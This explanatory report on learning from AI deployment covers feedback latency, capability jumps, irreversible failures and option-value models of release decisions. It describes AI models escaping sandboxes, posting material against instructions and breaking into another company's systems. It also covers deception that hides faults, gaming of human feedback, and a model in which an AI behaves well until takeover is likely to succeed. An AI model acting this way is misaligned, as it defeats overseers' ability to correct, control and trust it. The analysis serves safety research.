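# Learning from deployment when AI capabilities change fast and failures cannot be undone

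## How learning from deployment works and when it comes too late

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what happens in real use to make current and later systems safer. The case for it is that tests before release cover only what the testers thought of, while users bring tasks, tools and intentions that nobody at the company foresaw. Makers of ordinary software have worked this way for decades, releasing a version, collecting complaints and fixing the faults. The method is less reliable for AI because the abilities of new systems can grow quickly relative to the time a developer needs to notice and fix a fault, and because a sufficiently capable system might do damage that no later fix can undo.

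### OpenAI's two worlds and the release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains why the company learns from deployment. It contrasts two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. In a "discontinuous world", one system suddenly goes from solving toy problems to transforming society. Developers can prepare for that moment only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn about each system from the one before it. OpenAI used to hold the discontinuous view but now holds the continuous one, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

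OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may confine it to secure settings or trusted users, or release only tools that the AI has developed. It also lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes, so it does not present open release as the right way to address every risk.

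Its example of the older, discontinuous way of thinking was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and could continue a text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters. As *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes, OpenAI then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. It wanted findings from the smaller models to guide how it handled the larger ones.

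Some findings did bear on the decision. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one cohort had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans. By November it had credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three larger sizes. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they were monitoring public forums, where unskilled actors talk openly, and could not rule out work by criminal groups or states. More than five groups had also replicated GPT-2 by August, so withholding it could do little more than gain time.

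Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected the company's new description of it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. In TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he adds that an immediate full release would probably have gone well, but that this does not make it responsible given the information available in 2019. He worries more that treating the caution over GPT-2 as silly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release, so that the company ships unless they can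 show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The documents of 2019 mostly support his account. The February announcement cites deceptive, biased and abusive text as the reason for withholding the model and does not mention AGI. But according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved from withholding the code to a "staged release" in May, some months after the debut, so it seems to have worked out the method as it went. In any case, GPT-2 is a mild test, because nobody found a serious failure and OpenAI never reached the later steps of the process, in which a developer has to repair something in a hurry.

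### The loop and its deadline

A full cycle of learning from deployment starts with a failure. Someone notices it, engineers work out the cause, someone with the authority to act decides what to do, and a correction reaches the systems in use. Developers then have to apply the lesson to the tests, safeguards and training of the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such cycle, in which staff saw an internal model get round its restrictions, paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access.

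Each step can go wrong. Detection fails when nobody is looking in the right place, as with the GPT-2 monitoring. Diagnosis is hard when each action looks acceptable but the sequence adds up to something the user would have refused, which is why OpenAI's new monitor reviews whole sessions. A correction such as a rollback, which replaces a model or update with an earlier version, reaches only the copies the developer controls.

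A less obvious weakness arises when developers train a new model on outputs that users of the old model kept or preferred. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that this selection acts as a hidden reward, which pushes the new model towards whatever users favoured and can work directly against the safety training. Biases in the selection may also accumulate over generations. Models trained this way may therefore not learn what the developer intended.

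The time from the first occurrence of a failure to a correction that takes effect is the feedback latency. Written out, it is

$$L = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{correct}}.$$

If $H$ is the time from the first occurrence until the main harm becomes final, the loop prevents that harm only when $L < H$. In a hypothetical case, a developer needs three days to notice a fault, four to understand it, one to decide what to do and two to install a repair, so $L$ is ten days. That is fast enough if the harm takes a month to become final, but if it takes six hours, the same response comes more than nine days too late. If the harm is final immediately, $H$ is zero and no increase in speed can prevent it. Developers may still learn something from the failure that applies to the next system, provided someone is still able to build one.

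Developers can shorten $L$ by stopping the system before they understand the problem. For example, a monitor that suspends a session automatically takes diagnosis and most of the decision out of the urgent part of the sequence. The monitor still has to detect the danger, and it helps little if the action that triggers it has already caused the harm.

Developers need to repair the current system in time, but they also need to apply what they learned before they release more capable models. Suppose a developer needs four months to turn a failure into a reliable safeguard and releases a more capable model every two months. By the time the safeguard is ready, the current system may be safe enough, but two successors will have gone into use without it.

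### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a large increase in what a system can do that occurs between one measurement and the next, or before anyone can respond. People use the phrase for at least three different events, which have different remedies.

The underlying ability may rise suddenly, so that a slightly larger or longer-trained model can do something its predecessor could not do at all. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that this will not happen on a large scale. Under this assumption, called "approximate continuity", general capabilities will not leap if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues think that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very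 likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI's version of this assumption is far too strong. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible cases of discontinuous progress so far. These are his impressions, not measurements, but his main argument does not rely on them. Safety depends on whether old precautions keep working, and they can stop working at a particular point even when progress looks smooth.

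A smooth rise can also look like a jump if developers measure it too rarely. If an ability doubles every four months, a developer who measures it monthly sees steps of about 19%, while one who measures it yearly sees it grow eightfold. The continuity assumption made by Shah and colleagues does not rule this out, because they define continuity relative to inputs and explicitly not relative to calendar time. If AI systems come to do much of the research that improves AI systems, inputs could grow so fast that developers have very little time to notice a problem and react.

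*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the same concern in symbols. Let $C_{\text{AI}}$ stand for the capability of AI systems and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the capacity to control them, on a common scale, and let the gap be

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

Whenever $C_{\text{AI}}$ grows faster than $C_{\text{control}}$, the gap widens, even if both grow gradually. The paper notes that a widening gap may still be small, and that safeguards that began with a margin may keep enough of it. But the formula does show that the control problem can arise without a sudden leap, so evidence of smooth progress cannot by itself establish that the loop is fast enough.

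Finally, a new ability can appear when people give an existing model new tools or let it run for longer. A developer who tests only new models will miss it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts prompts and the databases a model can consult as part of the AI system, because they strongly affect what it can do. Running time had a similar effect in OpenAI's internal case. Earlier models gave up when they were blocked by their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, while the new one searched for an hour and found a way out. OpenAI had trained that model for long tasks, so running time was not the only difference, but the case shows how a ten-minute test could miss a failure that appears after an hour.

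Measuring more often helps developers catch changes that infrequent tests miss, and retesting after every change of tools or time limits helps them catch abilities that come from the set-up. Neither helps much with a sudden rise in a model's underlying ability. For that, developers have to keep the steps between models small, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that this is always practical. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

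### What cannot be undone

A failure is irreversible if its main harm remains after the developer has corrected or withdrawn the system. Such failures vary widely in severity.

Model weights and information cannot be recalled once they are public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone run the model. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so the remaining stages no longer served their purpose. When OpenAI's internal model posted a training method to a public site against instructions, the company closed the post quickly, but other participants had already copied the method into their own work. As far as anyone knows, that leak was harmless. A failure can be irreversible without being catastrophic,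 and developers can learn a good deal from failures of this kind.

In other cases the developer keeps full control of the system, but the system harms people who never agreed to take part. Switching off the model does not recover stolen data or bring back someone who has died. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, made this objection to OpenAI's account when he told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. A society may accept small, scattered harms in return for better systems later, as it does with cars and medicines, but accepting very large harms for that reason makes no sense. Shah and colleagues write that severe risks need a radically different approach, because developers cannot wait for them to happen before deciding how to mitigate them.

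The most serious failure is losing the ability to correct the system at all. A model might copy itself to computers outside the company, or sabotage the monitoring and training that its developer would use to repair it. This breaks the feedback loop, and $L$ then has no finite value. Mowshowitz defends the GPT-2 release on the grounds that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test a theory about a model's effects while one can still turn the model off. He accepts the practice for present systems, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. The next section discusses whether anyone could get useful practice before the first critical try, which is the first occasion on which a failure of the safety measures could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

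### Use inside the company

Companies use their models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Stix and colleagues define this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that this period lasted roughly six months for GPT-4. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, it lasted at least six weeks, from 24 February 2026 to the announcement on 7 April. For GPT-5, they can document only three weeks of outside safety testing, and the internal period may have been longer.

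This partly helps the learning loop, because the users are few and the company can watch them closely and cut off access within minutes. Mowshowitz argues that developers can responsibly be much bolder with such closed deployment than with open release, since they have better options when something goes wrong. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports his argument up to a point. Limited internal use exposed behaviour that the existing tests had missed, and the company dealt with it before giving more people access.

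But internal models also have opportunities that public ones lack. Delaney and colleagues list access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the model weights, and note that staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions that have no safety filters. A developer has no control over a stolen copy of the weights. A model that helps build its successor could corrupt the successor's training data or tests, so that the step meant to apply lessons from deployment passes on the fault instead. Such interference may compound before anyone detects it.

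Testing a model internally can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the situation to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

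Outsiders can do little to speed up the loop because they seldom know it is running. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed its model's unauthorised public post at least ten weeks after the event. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that existing rules do not specify which facts about such use a company must reveal. Delaney and colleagues note that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A regulator who hears of a failure on the fifteenth day can help contain it only if the harm is not yet irreversible.

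## Arguments about failures that allow only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that AI developers will eventually face a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it. The essay lists reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of such AI. He sets a low standard for success at aligning AI, which means giving it aims that do not lead it to harm people. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and the chance to retry after every failure, but he expects them to have neither.

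### The argument in steps

The essay is a loose list of points, but its case against trial and error comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. At some point developers will run an AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
3. What developers know about its safety must therefore come from weaker systems or from theory.
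4. Weaker systems differ so much from the dangerous one that some problems appear only in the dangerous one, or return there after an earlier fix.
5. No existing theory predicts what those problems will be.
6. Developers cannot escape the test by holding back, because others would soon build the same thing.

Conclusion: with present methods, developers will probably fail on the first critical try.

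How much experience developers gather before that try depends partly on how quickly AI passes the human level. *The Problem*, an essay that makes a similar case, argues that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every capacity. That would leave few systems in between to learn from. Yudkowsky supposes that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. This would put developers under pressure to make the attempt rather than hold back, but it would not affect what they could learn beforehand. The main dispute is over how closely weaker systems resemble the dangerous one.

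Yudkowsky thinks survivable failures are a poor guide to lethal ones. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it kill people and then marking the result as wrong, so all of its training has to happen where its mistakes are survivable. A more capable AI then finds options it never had in training. He also estimates, roughly, that if deception appears about midway in the order in which alignment problems naturally arise, around half of them will first arise after it. Developers will then be looking for those problems in systems whose good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because an AI that deceives its developers can hide its other faults. They could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every lethal one, reproduce it in the right form and find a fix that still works in the dangerous system.

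His evidence for a sudden break is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and for tens of thousands of years people's desires led them to do so fairly well. Then technology advanced quickly, and contraception let people satisfy many of the same desires without having children. This is a single case, and developers can inspect motives and repair a design, which natural selection could not do. But it does show that behaviour can look well adjusted for a very long time before it changes.

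Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the conclusion the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument with examples from engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander in person once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and NASA lost it for good. Rollback and monitoring can fail in the same way, because they help only as long as the AI leaves them intact.

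Readers objected that more care on Earth would have caught the Viking mistake. This objection is weaker for the loss of the Mars Observer probe, because no test on Earth could have exactly reproduced the conditions that engineers think destroyed it. Their best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA also understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands how present-day AIs work internally.

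### Whether a critical try exists and what people can learn before it

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates the claim that there will be a first critical try from the claim, often conflated with it, that developers cannot learn enough beforehand to get it right. Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay, points out that critical tries are common. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would die if it were poisoned and could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Whether a failure would be final is separate from how likely it is. Readers of *Irretrievability* made a similar point about its comparison with war, noting that both sides get only one attempt and one of them often wins.

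Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a difficult task that people got right the first time. Engineers prepared for it in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. He thinks the worry about AI is mainly that developers cannot prepare for it in this way, and he leaves open whether that is true.

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. No single AI would reach that point if power stayed widely spread and defensive technology kept improving, and he argues that society should work to maintain these conditions. Groups of AIs are harder to guard against, because defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take other superintelligent AIs, which would add to the threat if they could coordinate with the hacker.

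AIs that never coordinate could also cause an irreversible failure together. Suppose one AI escapes from a company and copies itself across servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second begins, but if they are days apart, people may have to fight both at once. So how quickly a society learns of problems and corrects them partly determines which failures are final. A fast society could survive a series of escapes that would overwhelm a slower one.

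Developers may not notice when the first critical try happens. An AI's chance of a successful takeover could rise over several generations, with no obvious moment at which it becomes dangerous, and if all goes well they will probably build something more powerful and face the same bet again. If each of 100 systems carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. More generally, if system $n$ carries an independent risk $p_n$ below 1, the chance of never failing is

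$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n),$$

which is greater than zero only if the sum of all the $p_n$ is finite. A commenter on *Irretrievability* drew the practical consequence, which is that a risk falling in proportion to $1/n$ does not fall fast enough. Developers would have to become safer more quickly than that, or at some point stop building more dangerous systems.

### Problems that stay hidden

A sudden leap in ability can make the learning loop fail. In a 2022 essay on worlds where iterative design fails, the alignment researcher John Wentworth concentrates on failures that need no leap. He argues that if people can see the problems and fix them, humanity probably survives anyway, so researchers should work on the cases where people cannot see the problems.

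Wentworth gives the example of a software company in which an executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have at least as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has the same effect. People judge an AI's outputs, and training makes the outputs they liked more common. This removes faults that the judges notice and rewards faults that they overlook, even if the AI is weak and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

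*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers noticed, and nobody was harmed, but if the trick had fooled them completely, they would have recorded it as a success.

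Critics replied that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a loop that works and one that fails. They argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and may still do enough good to change the outcome. Wentworth answered that extra research on the method would change the outcome too rarely to matter, though he had no measurements to support this. The critics are right that a flawed method can be worth using, but developers cannot measure its benefit by counting the remaining complaints, because hidden faults produce none.

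Sometimes nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. It works as promised, the plans spread, and someone later discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb. In other cases the harm appears too slowly for a short test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage it did to people.

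Developers could ask an AI what they have overlooked, but then they have to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder while two AIs advise him. One warns that the powder will explode, and the other says the enemy is preparing a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and the obvious test, mixing the powder himself, could cause an explosion.

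### Why smooth progress does not settle the question

The hidden failures above don't require a large increase in ability, so they could also occur in OpenAI's continuous world. Small increases in ability can also lead to a large change in behaviour if an AI behaves well only because it would be caught misbehaving.

Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. A thief has good reason to repay the ten dollars. They could then steal the billion without having become any cleverer, because only the potential gain has changed.

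A simple model shows how the switch could happen. Suppose an AI wants control and compares trying to seize it with continuing to behave well. It gains $G$ if the attempt succeeds, loses $C$ if people catch it, and gives itself a probability $p$ of success. It makes the attempt if

$$pG > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

If an AI would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by taking over, it waits until $p$, its probability of success, is above 0.9. Suppose $p$ rises in equal steps across four successive models, from 0.70 to 0.78, 0.86 and 0.94. The first three models behave just as a harmless AI would, and the fourth tries to take over. The developers would have three reassuring results, and the trend in behaviour would give them no reason to expect the fourth. The numbers are invented, but they show that danger can rise abruptly even when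 ability rises smoothly.

An AI's behaviour can change outside a test without the AI planning it. Korzekwa recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he moved each mutant into a separate test environment, measured how fast it replicated and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating when they received them. Selection had produced a simple form of what AI researchers call evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested. Ofria found out because he could safely watch the organisms outside the test. If their behaviour there had been fatal to him, the only evidence he would have had beforehand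 was that they passed the test.

### Replies from those who expect to learn more

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates the two. Christiano expects experiments and non-fatal failures to give plenty of feedback about what works, so that ordinary research and development could solve much of the problem. He does not assume that alignment is solvable, because researchers took it on for its importance, whereas they usually choose problems they have some hope of solving.

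In 2026 the argument resumed in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Yudkowsky's defenders said he had always asked whether people would learn enough, and never claimed they would learn nothing. One compared his critics to someone who is asked whether a painter will sell enough to pay the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter pointed out that the post gives no argument that would establish how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to dangerous ones. This seems right, because space probes and wars show that preparation can fall short, but not by how much it will for AI.

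A lesson from a survivable failure helps with an unsurvivable one only if both have the same cause, developers can see that cause in the weaker system, and the repair still works when the AI is capable enough to look for a way around it. Flattery probably meets the first two conditions, because training on human approval encourages it in weak and strong systems alike and users can recognise it. Good behaviour that depends on the risk of being caught meets neither, because that risk stops deterring the AI once it can win against humans, and developers see nothing wrong until then.

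A more specific reply is that small failures will come before large ones. Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study the problem. The model above makes this plausible, since an AI will act too early and fail if it overrates its chances, or if it has little to lose because its developer is about to replace it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have been a warning of this sort. Carlsmith also says developers could learn from catching an AI attempting a takeover.

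The AIs that get caught deceiving developers are the ones that do it clumsily. If developers then train a model until the deception disappears, it may have become honest or it may have learned to deceive more carefully, and they see the same improvement either way. *AGI Ruin* likewise argues that training against any detector of bad thoughts favours thoughts that are harder to detect as well as better ones. So catching deception early helps with a later, more capable system only if the repair removes the AI's reason to deceive. Developers can get better evidence of that by keeping some of their tests out of training, but they still rely on the AI not recognising those tests.

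Another commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that developers could benefit whether dangerous motives appear early or late. If they appear early, researchers can study them in weak systems, and if they appear late, researchers will have had capable, well-behaved AIs to help with safety work in the meantime. The argument's strength is that nobody has to know the date in advance, but developers do have to know which case they are in. A model that shows no sign of deception may be hiding it, so handing it safety research is sensible only if it is not deceptive or if people can check its work, which Wentworth's medieval lord could not have done with his advisers.

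*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to manage the change from one model to the next. This is a fair answer to the objection that the gap between today's chatbots and a distant superintelligence is too wide. It works for faults that grow with ability and become visible before the next model arrives, but not for the four models in the example, where the last step was no larger than the others. A commenter on the essay added that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to cover it up. If so, the checks become less reliable as the models improve.

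Supporters of iterative deployment also argue that withholding systems would leave society unprepared. OpenAI says that steady releases let people understand the technology and adapt to it. The discussion of other dangerous technologies in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) shows how strong this argument can be. People protect themselves from fire with fire codes, better materials, alarms and inspections, rather than by making matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. Institutions take a long time to build such defences. If a company kept its systems secret until they were extremely capable, hospitals, banks and governments would have to adapt all at once, perhaps when a rival released something similar.

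Much of this preparation would carry over to stronger AI, because the weaknesses it addresses lie outside the AI. Fixing a hospital's insecure software, for example, helps against both weak and strong AI attackers. But people cannot learn from weak systems how a strong one will act when it is able to win. Defences that run on AI could also fail together with the system they guard against. The need for preparation is therefore a good reason to let people meet weaker systems early, but not to release the first system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

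### The atmosphere calculation

If experience cannot settle whether a system is safe, people have to work out the answer in advance. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to do this when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life on Earth. Hans Bethe made calculations on the question before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945, and report LA-602 followed in 1946. Nielsen recounts that physicists that year considered a thermonuclear bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms, and concluded that it would not ignite the air. The bombs of 1945 had not done so, but this could not establish that a much more powerful kind of bomb would be safe.

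The calculation was possible because a fire in the atmosphere needs energy to keep going. Let $P_{\text{fusion}}(T)$ be the power that fusing nitrogen releases at temperature $T$, and $P_{\text{loss}}(T)$ the power that the hot region loses, mainly as radiation. The reaction dies out if

$$P_{\text{loss}}(T) > P_{\text{fusion}}(T)$$

at every temperature the explosion can produce. Physicists did not need to know the fusion rate exactly. They could assume a rate higher than the true one, and if the losses were still greater, the conclusion held. They knew the mechanism they were worried about, and they could study its parts in harmless experiments, because the same physical laws apply in a laboratory and in an explosion. Nitrogen also does not behave differently when someone is measuring it.

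Even so, a calculation covers only what people put into it. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in it would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. The designers could correct the lithium mistake for the next bomb, but nobody would have survived to correct a similar mistake about nitrogen.

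Nobody can calculate from a model's weights what its motives are or what it would do if it were more capable and able to escape control. Research into models' internal workings may eventually make this easier. One commenter on *Irretrievability* put much of his remaining hope in such research because it could let people catch a system going wrong before the damage is done. To do that, they would have to detect dangerous plans in the model whose failure could not be undone, including plans unlike any that researchers had seen before.

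The argument most like the nitrogen calculation is that an AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety arguments to take this form. Developers can make this argument without knowing the AI's motives, and they can leave a margin for error, as the physicists did. But they have to consider every route to the harm. Korzekwa notes that an AI without internet access might still manipulate the people around it or exploit weaknesses in its hardware. A capable AI might also search for a route its developers forgot, a problem the physicists did not face with nitrogen. Developers would also have to make the argument again each time the AI became more capable, before they switched it on.

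## Decision models: release, wait or try on a small scale

Developers who cannot prove that a new AI system is safe must choose whether to release it, hold it back, or let a few people use it first. Economists have compared choices of this kind since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop wild land. Which option is best depends mainly on whether the choice can be undone and on where the missing information comes from.

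### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer has a finished system and two periods in which to use it. A safe system yields a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a probability of 0.1 that the system is dangerous, in which case it yields nothing and does harm of 200 once released. Releasing it fully at once is worth

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 200 = -2.$$

Never releasing it is worth 0, so by an ordinary cost-benefit calculation the developer should keep it back. Releasing it in the second period with no new information is even worse, at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$. But suppose time alone reveals whether the system is dangerous, perhaps because researchers elsewhere finish a study. The developer can then wait one period and release the system only if it is safe, which has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

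The ordinary sum gave waiting a value of 0 because it left out the later choice. The missing 9 is the quasi-option value, an idea that Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced for irreversible development. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, write it as

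$$QOV = \hat{V}(0) - V^*(0),$$

where $\hat{V}(0)$ is the value of holding back now if the information will arrive before the next choice, and $V^*(0)$ is the value of holding back if it will not. The difference is never negative, since a developer can always ignore what it learns. Fisher and Hanemann add that this is a correction to a faulty sum and not an extra benefit. An analyst who has already allowed for the later choice must not add it again.

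Full release can be better than waiting even when waiting has a positive quasi-option value. If the probability of danger were 0.01, waiting would still have a quasi-option value of 2, but full release would be worth 17.8 and waiting only 9.9. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about land, arguing that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but that those benefits may still exceed its costs.

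The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*: a rational person who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today. The people in their experiment behaved this way. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any level between nothing and everything, as AI companies can.

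### When only use brings the information

In the example so far, the developer learns by doing nothing. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which the information comes only from going ahead. Others call the two passive and active learning. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and the economist A. Myrick Freeman separately pointed out that the case for delay changes when learning is dependent. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. If only some development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger.

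Fisher and Hanemann accepted this but thought it unusual for environmental harm. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. Laboratory tests of an AI model resemble that research, but a company may discover what people will try to do with the model only from its users.

If only use can reveal the danger in the example, waiting is worth nothing, because the developer knows no more in the second period than in the first. The choice is then between never releasing the system and running a pilot, say at one tenth of the full scale. Suppose harm scales with exposure, so that a dangerous pilot does harm of 20, while a safe one yields 1. A pilot that always reveals the danger is worth

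$$0.9 \times (1 + 10) - 0.1 \times 20 = 7.9,$$

which is almost as good as waiting for free information.

A real pilot may miss the danger. Let $r$ be the probability that a dangerous system gives itself away during the pilot. If it does not, the developer releases it fully and it does a further 200 of harm, so the plan is worth

$$7.9 - 0.1 \times (1-r) \times 200 = 20r - 12.1.$$

This is positive only if $r$ is above about 0.6. A single period of full release has a positive expected value only when the probability of danger is below 10/210, or about 4.8%, so a clean pilot has to lower the developer's estimate from 10% to below that level. If $r$ is below 0.55, the estimate stays too high even after a clean result. A sensible developer would then refuse to release the system whatever the pilot showed, so running the pilot would bring an expected loss of 1.1 and no benefit. The next section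 covers the statistics of how likely a trial is to reveal a rare failure.

The pilot may also do all the harm by itself. If a dangerous system does the full harm of 200 at one tenth of the scale, the plan is worth $0.9 \times 11 - 0.1 \times 200 = -10.1$, even if the developer learns immediately afterwards whether the system is dangerous. A pilot that reveals this perfectly is worthwhile only if a dangerous system would do less than about half of the full harm during it.

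| Choice | Condition | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | none | −2 |
| Never release | none | 0 |
| Wait one period | time alone reveals the danger | 9 |
| Pilot at one tenth | harm scales; the pilot always reveals the danger | 7.9 |
| Pilot at one tenth | harm scales; the pilot reveals it 80% of the time | 3.9 |
| Pilot at one tenth | harm scales; the pilot reveals it half the time | −1.1 |
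| Pilot at one tenth | a dangerous pilot does the whole harm | −10.1 |

A small trial therefore helps only if harm scales with exposure and the trial is likely to reveal the danger. Bad medical advice probably meets both conditions. A chatbot that gives it to a tenth as many people harms roughly a tenth as many, and some of them or their doctors will complain. A model that can copy itself to outside computers fails the first condition, because one careless session may be enough. An AI that behaves well until it can win against humans fails the second, because $r$ is close to zero for as long as the pilot is safe.

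Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right amount of development depends on how much information each amount produces. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything, which would make the smallest possible pilot best. But a small pilot's low cost is no advantage if the pilot reveals almost nothing.

### Two models of AI adoption

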